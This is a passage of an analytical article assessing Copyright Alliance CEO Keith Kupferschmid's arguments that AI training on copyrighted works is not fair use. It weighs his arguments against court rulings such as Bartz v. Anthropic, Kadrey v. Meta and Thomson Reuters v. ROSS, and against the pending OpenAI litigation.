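His response to the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is harder to reconcile with his other positions. Senator Marsha Blackburn released the draft on 18 March 2026. Two days later the White House published its own framework for AI legislation, in which it called training on copyrighted material lawful but advised Congress to leave the question to the courts. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026) reprints a statement in which Kupferschmid praised both documents. He welcomed the White House's deference to the courts, noting that the Supreme Court has ruled out "bright-line rules"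 on fair use. He also "especially" applauded Blackburn's provisions on AI training, one of which would create a bright-line rule by settling the fair use question by statute in copyright owners' favor. His objection to Congress deciding the issue therefore seems to depend on which way Congress would decide it. That September, the Alliance gave Blackburn an award for decades of support for creators.

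A related bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a federal property right in their voice and likeness. It had not left committee when lawmakers reintroduced it in 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Because the bill covers imitation of a person rather than copying of a work, it would not decide whether developers need licences for training.

### The White House and the China argument

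On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other copyright owners. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that the brief is only advisory and appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases. According to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, it surprised key agencies. The Alliance filed a brief supporting the copyright owners on 29 October.

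In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the military and intelligence services need advanced AI, so legal rules that make AI much harder to develop put the country's security at risk and "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". It said paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. It also raised a concern about competition at home, because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the fees. The department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

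Kupferschmid had been answering versions of this argument for over a year. In his op-ed he quoted opponents who called a court ruling against AI companies "the single biggest near-term threat to American AI dominance". He made four main points in reply:

1. An exception for AI would be a "gift to China", because it would let China take American works for free. The United States should set a global standard by requiring licences and enforcing its rights abroad.
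2. American books, films and music spread American values, so weakening the industries that make them harms national security.
3. Indiscriminate scraping brings Chinese propaganda into American chatbots. He cited a 2025 report by the American Security Project, a think tank, which found chatbots repeating it in both Chinese and English. Licensed, curated material would be more reliable.
4. AI companies already pay for chips, energy and engineers, and can pay for creative works too.

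The first point does not rebut the Justice Department's argument. A Chinese developer can copy American novels whether or not American developers need a licence, so a US licensing rule raises costs for American companies without reducing anyone else's access. Enforcement against China might narrow the difference, but Kupferschmid has not explained how American copyright owners would enforce their rights against companies beyond the reach of US courts.

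The propaganda argument supports choosing training material carefully. A developer could filter out state media without buying any licences, or buy licences and keep scraping. He also mentioned reports that China had used ChatGPT to run influence campaigns, but such misuse of a finished product has no bearing on how OpenAI got its training data.

His fourth point is the strongest because the dispute is largely about cost. The Justice Department's concern about competition with China would be serious if licences added a great deal to what developers spend on computing, or if negotiations delayed new models by months, but the effect would be slight if licences added only a little. Neither the department nor Kupferschmid has estimated the cost, and the department was careful not to call licensing an existential threat to the industry. On domestic competition, the Copyright Alliance says that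 many small and medium-sized AI companies have built their whole businesses on licensed works. This shows that small companies can afford some licences, but not that they could afford enough material to train a model that competes with OpenAI's.

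## His case against fair use for AI training, and the replies

Kupferschmid told The Capitol Forum in July 2025 that courts have to decide fair use case by case, looking at what a developer copied, where the copies came from and what the developer built with them. He accepts that some research and analysis will qualify, when nobody already sells licences for that use and the system is unlikely to produce infringing output. He thought most of the lawsuits then pending involved training that probably isn't fair use and shouldn't be.

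The Copyright Alliance's position paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the same position, calling fair use "particularly unlikely" when a commercial system generates works that compete with the ones it trained on. It also treats copying works for training and the output as separate infringements, so a developer can be liable for training even if the model never reproduces anything.

Kupferschmid expects the answer to vary by medium. He said some music generators copy no existing music, because there are only so many notes and chords. That weakens the case of a music company that did copy. He conceded that a language model needs a lot of text.

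The main US rulings so far come from three cases:

- *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. A start-up called ROSS trained a legal search engine with material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A Delaware federal court rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on 29 September 2026.
- *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in northern California held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not.
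- *Kadrey v. Meta*. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had too little evidence of market harm.

Kupferschmid prefers the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training as a guide, though it does not bind courts. He called it very thoughtful, but he disagrees with an important part of it.

### Which purpose counts

AI companies say that copying books to train a model serves a completely different purpose from reading them. Kupferschmid calls training an intermediate step and wants courts to look at the ultimate use. He gives the example of a developer that copies all of Stephen King's books. He sees "a very good argument" that the copying is transformative if the resulting system only writes thank-you notes, but thinks the case is very different if it writes novels like King's.

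In both versions, the developer copies the same books in full and uses them to adjust a model, but the product differs. A thank-you note serves a different purpose from a horror novel, which helps the developer on the first factor, and nobody buys one instead of the other, which helps on the fourth. The horror novels the model generates share King's purpose and might take some of his readers.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to judge, because the same model writes thank-you notes, horror stories and computer code. Kupferschmid's example leaves unclear whether a judge should assess the chatbot by its most competitive use, its most common one or all of them. The Alliance accepts in its paper that imitating an artist's style is not infringement, so a novel that borrows only King's style is lawful. Yet under Kupferschmid's test, the copying done for training could be unlawful because it helps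 to produce such novels.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, gives a careful version of the opposing argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither party in the OpenAI case. He argues that courts have long allowed technical copying that does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience, unless it causes significant market harm. One of his precedents is *Sega v. Accolade*, in which Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The copying was fair use even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's.

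Kupferschmid answers that such cases were about making programs work together. The difference matters because Accolade wanted functional details that copyright does not protect, while a language model also learns from how novelists write. Sag and Kupferschmid are closer than they first appear, because both think outputs matter. Sag asks whether a system reproduces protected expression under realistic conditions, while Kupferschmid asks whether its output competes with the originals.

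OpenAI's evidence addresses Sag's question. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Kupferschmid says that models can reproduce works verbatim and may be storing them in compressed form. The count is evidence of how often users receive copied text, but it can't establish what a model stores.

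#### Warhol and Google Books

Kupferschmid relies heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and Warhol's foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith, because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. Kupferschmid correctly concludes that being transformative is only part of the first factor and does not decide a case. His claim that the decision had "basically overruled" many earlier ones is too strong, because the Court considered only the first factor and cited the Google Books decision with approval. The Alliance's October 2026 brief uses the milder phrase "significantly undermined".

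In the Google Books case, decided in 2015, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let Google scan millions of library books for a search tool that displayed short snippets. Kupferschmid distinguishes it from AI training on five grounds:

1. Google did not use the books to make new books.
2. It used the information in them, whereas AI developers use the expression.
3. It had safeguards to stop people from reassembling a book out of snippets.
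4. There was no licensing market for what it did.
5. It worked from legitimate copies.

The last ground is strong against a developer that used pirated books but irrelevant to one that bought them. The third also depends on the developer, since Kupferschmid acknowledges that some have begun to add safeguards. The second is the most contested. Google also copied every word, and it won largely because its users saw so little of the text.

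#### What the courts decided about purpose

Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative. Kupferschmid complained that Alsup was so taken with the technology that he never applied the legal test for transformative use. This is unfair to Alsup, who wrote that Anthropic's models had trained on books to create something different, not to replicate or supplant them. On the day Kupferschmid testified in the House, Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a Senate subcommittee that both judges were right about purpose. The Copyright Office also expected training to be transformative in many cases, and Kupferschmid said he disagreed with it on this point more than marginally.

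The Third Circuit has given him better support. Under *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a developer can lose even if its users never see any protected text. The court described how a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train ROSS's system. Many of the questions in them came from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, because the search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright. The court still ruled against ROSS, holding that it had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

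Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling does not bind courts in New York or California, and ROSS's system was not generative. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the Alliance's conclusion. Kupferschmid was more careful in 2025, when he said the facts were unlike those of most AI cases but the lower court's method was instructive. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that Westlaw's headnotes should not have had copyright under the merger doctrine, which denies protection when there are very few ways to express an idea.

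### Lost licences and market dilution

Kupferschmid thinks market harm, the fourth fair use factor, should decide most of these cases. In the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026), he called it "the Big Kahuna" and cited a 1985 Supreme Court decision that ranked it the most important factor. He wrote that copyright owners already sell training licences, so a developer that copies without one deprives them of a fee. He argued that the market for those licences would collapse if courts declared training fair use.

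Critics call this circular because an owner can charge only for uses that need permission. If the copying is fair, the developer owes nothing, so the owner has not lost a fee. Otherwise a reviewer who quotes a novel would harm the novelist by not paying for the quotation, and the fourth factor would favour the owner every time. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* makes this objection to the Office's report. Sag adds that developers pay for some licences to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, so those licences do not prove that a wider market exists. Both California judges refused to count lost training fees, a view that Kupferschmid said "doesn't make a lot of sense".

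Two Second Circuit decisions that the Alliance cites partly answer the circularity objection. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the court counted the fees that publishers lost when a company photocopied journal articles, because a workable system for selling permission already existed. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), it ruled against a service that let clients search and watch television clips, finding the service somewhat transformative but giving more weight to Fox's lost licensing revenue. In both cases, though, people read or watched the works themselves, as a paying customer would, whereas nobody reads the copies in a training set. A judge who finds training highly transformative may well discount the lost fees, as the California judges did, so Kupferschmid's licensing argument depends a good deal on his argument about purpose.

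Sag also says licensing at internet scale is impossible. Kupferschmid likes to quote Chhabria, who called it "ridiculous" to suggest that a ruling against Meta would stop the technology. Meta expected its AI products to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Chhabria thought companies with such prospects would find a way to pay. That revenue could cover many fees, but it would not help a developer find the owners of billions of web pages.

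Market dilution is a separate theory of harm that does not depend on licences. If AI systems produce ten thousand romance novels a month, a human romance writer might lose sales even if none of them copies her plots or sentences. Alsup rejected this theory, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc* (Chhabria, 2025), the judge called the comparison "inapt" because one person with an AI system can generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought unlicensed training would be illegal in most cases, as Mass Law Blog reports, but the plaintiffs had not proved dilution. The Copyright Office also endorsed the theory, while recognising that it was new.

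Kupferschmid says the decision gave future plaintiffs a "roadmap". Those plaintiffs will need evidence that readers buy AI-written books instead of human ones, and his warnings of "starving artists" are not evidence of this. His King example is also a poor fit, because Chhabria expected dilution to hurt new writers more than established ones, whose readers look for them by name.

Opponents object to the rule as well as the evidence. The Authors Alliance told the New York court that dilution contradicts copyright precedent. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes its warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for collective harms. If a developer removed one romance writer's books from its training set, the flood of AI romances would be almost the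 same, so copying her books is hard to identify as the cause of her losses. Sag allows that narrower forms of indirect substitution might count. Kupferschmid has not answered the point about causation.

### Pirated copies

Kupferschmid drops the case-by-case approach for pirated sources. He told The Capitol Forum that using them should be "an all-out disqualifier, period, end of story". He knows that courts have sometimes excused people who obtained a work dishonestly, but says those cases involved a single copy, often after the person had tried to get one properly. He said that Anthropic and Meta took enormous numbers of books knowing that this would hurt the owners, and that the decision went up to management.

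He returned to the subject in September 2026 with a four-part series, beginning with *AI's Piracy Problem* (Kupferschmid, 2026). Two parts, both titled *Fair Use Is Not a Shield AI Companies Can Use*, applied the four fair use factors to pirated copies. The last, *You Can't Steal Your Way to Fair Use*, discussed "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse help to someone who behaved wrongly in the matter at issue.

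The Supreme Court has given him little encouragement. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it doubted whether bad faith has any role in fair use. The Second Circuit was more receptive in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), where it held it against critics that they had obtained a training manual improperly, but still thought their use was probably fair. The Alliance cites *NXIVM* in its brief and asks only that piracy "weigh heavily", which is less than Kupferschmid wants. The Copyright Office similarly said that knowing use of pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question. Even Sag accepts that lawful access may sometimes be relevant to market harm.

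The two California judges disagreed. Alsup treated Anthropic's copies as separate uses. He ruled that training was fair use, as was buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Kupferschmid said Anthropic was liable for training on pirated works until a listener pointed out that Alsup had objected to the library.

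Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, and excused them. This is awkward for Kupferschmid, who wants courts to consider ultimate purpose when they judge training. If they do the same with downloads, they can excuse a pirated source because the product is transformative. Alsup's method gives Kupferschmid the result he wants on piracy, but only by separating acts that he elsewhere wants judges to view together. Chhabria left open whether Meta's use of torrents had also distributed books unlawfully.

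Anthropic settled *Bartz* in September 2025, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work. The payment was for the pirated copies, so it doesn't set a price for a training licence. The settlement also sets no legal precedent, but its size gives other developers a strong reason to avoid shadow libraries.

### The OpenAI case

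The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November.

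In its brief, the Copyright Alliance argues that AI training has no transformative purpose and that, even if Stein finds one, he should not treat it as decisive. It distinguishes the precedents OpenAI relies on, including Google Books, image search engines and reverse engineering, and says that *Kadrey* and *Bartz* are poor guides. It cites OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, and the New York Times's deal with Amazon, as evidence of a licensing market. These examples are well chosen because they show parties to the lawsuit buying and selling licences. The section on piracy cites a blog post on unclean hands that Kupferschmid had published a month earlier.

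Fischer and Flynn reported that the Justice Department, whose argument about China and licensing costs Kupferschmid disputes, also told Stein that training is fair use because it is new and transformative. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) noted that OpenAI mentioned none of the opposing briefs. Harfield (2026), writing for the Alliance, said that most of the briefs supported the copyright owners, though Stein has no reason to weigh them by number.

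A brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, may be more useful to him because it treats training and retrieval separately. The foundation thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, probably was not. Kupferschmid had singled out that technique in 2025 as the reason newspapers have especially strong cases. Stein could agree with him about retrieval and still reject his view of training.

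### His forecasts

In July 2025 Kupferschmid predicted that both California rulings would reach the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and that it would probably overturn both. The *Bartz* settlement kept one of them from reaching that court. In late October 2026 Sag was still citing both rulings as authority, and the Alliance was still arguing against them. Kupferschmid had reasoned that two conflicting opinions could not both survive. The judges disagreed on dilution and piracy, but they agreed that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as Bruni (2026) points out in *Training on Trial*. An appeals court could uphold that result and choose between their reasons.

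He was right that *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* would probably be the first case decided on appeal, and that Anthropic might have to pay billions.

Kupferschmid's prediction that New York courts would favor copyright owners more is still untested. He said the Second Circuit would have rejected Anthropic's scanning of printed books. The court ruled in 2024 against the Internet Archive, which lent out scans of books it owned, but it also allowed the mass scanning in Google Books. *Texaco* and *TVEyes* support Kupferschmid's argument about licensing, while Sag bases much of his argument on Google Books and a related decision about university libraries. Stein has to follow all of these precedents, so Kupferschmid's confidence in New York is reasonable on licensing but harder to justify on the purpose of the use.
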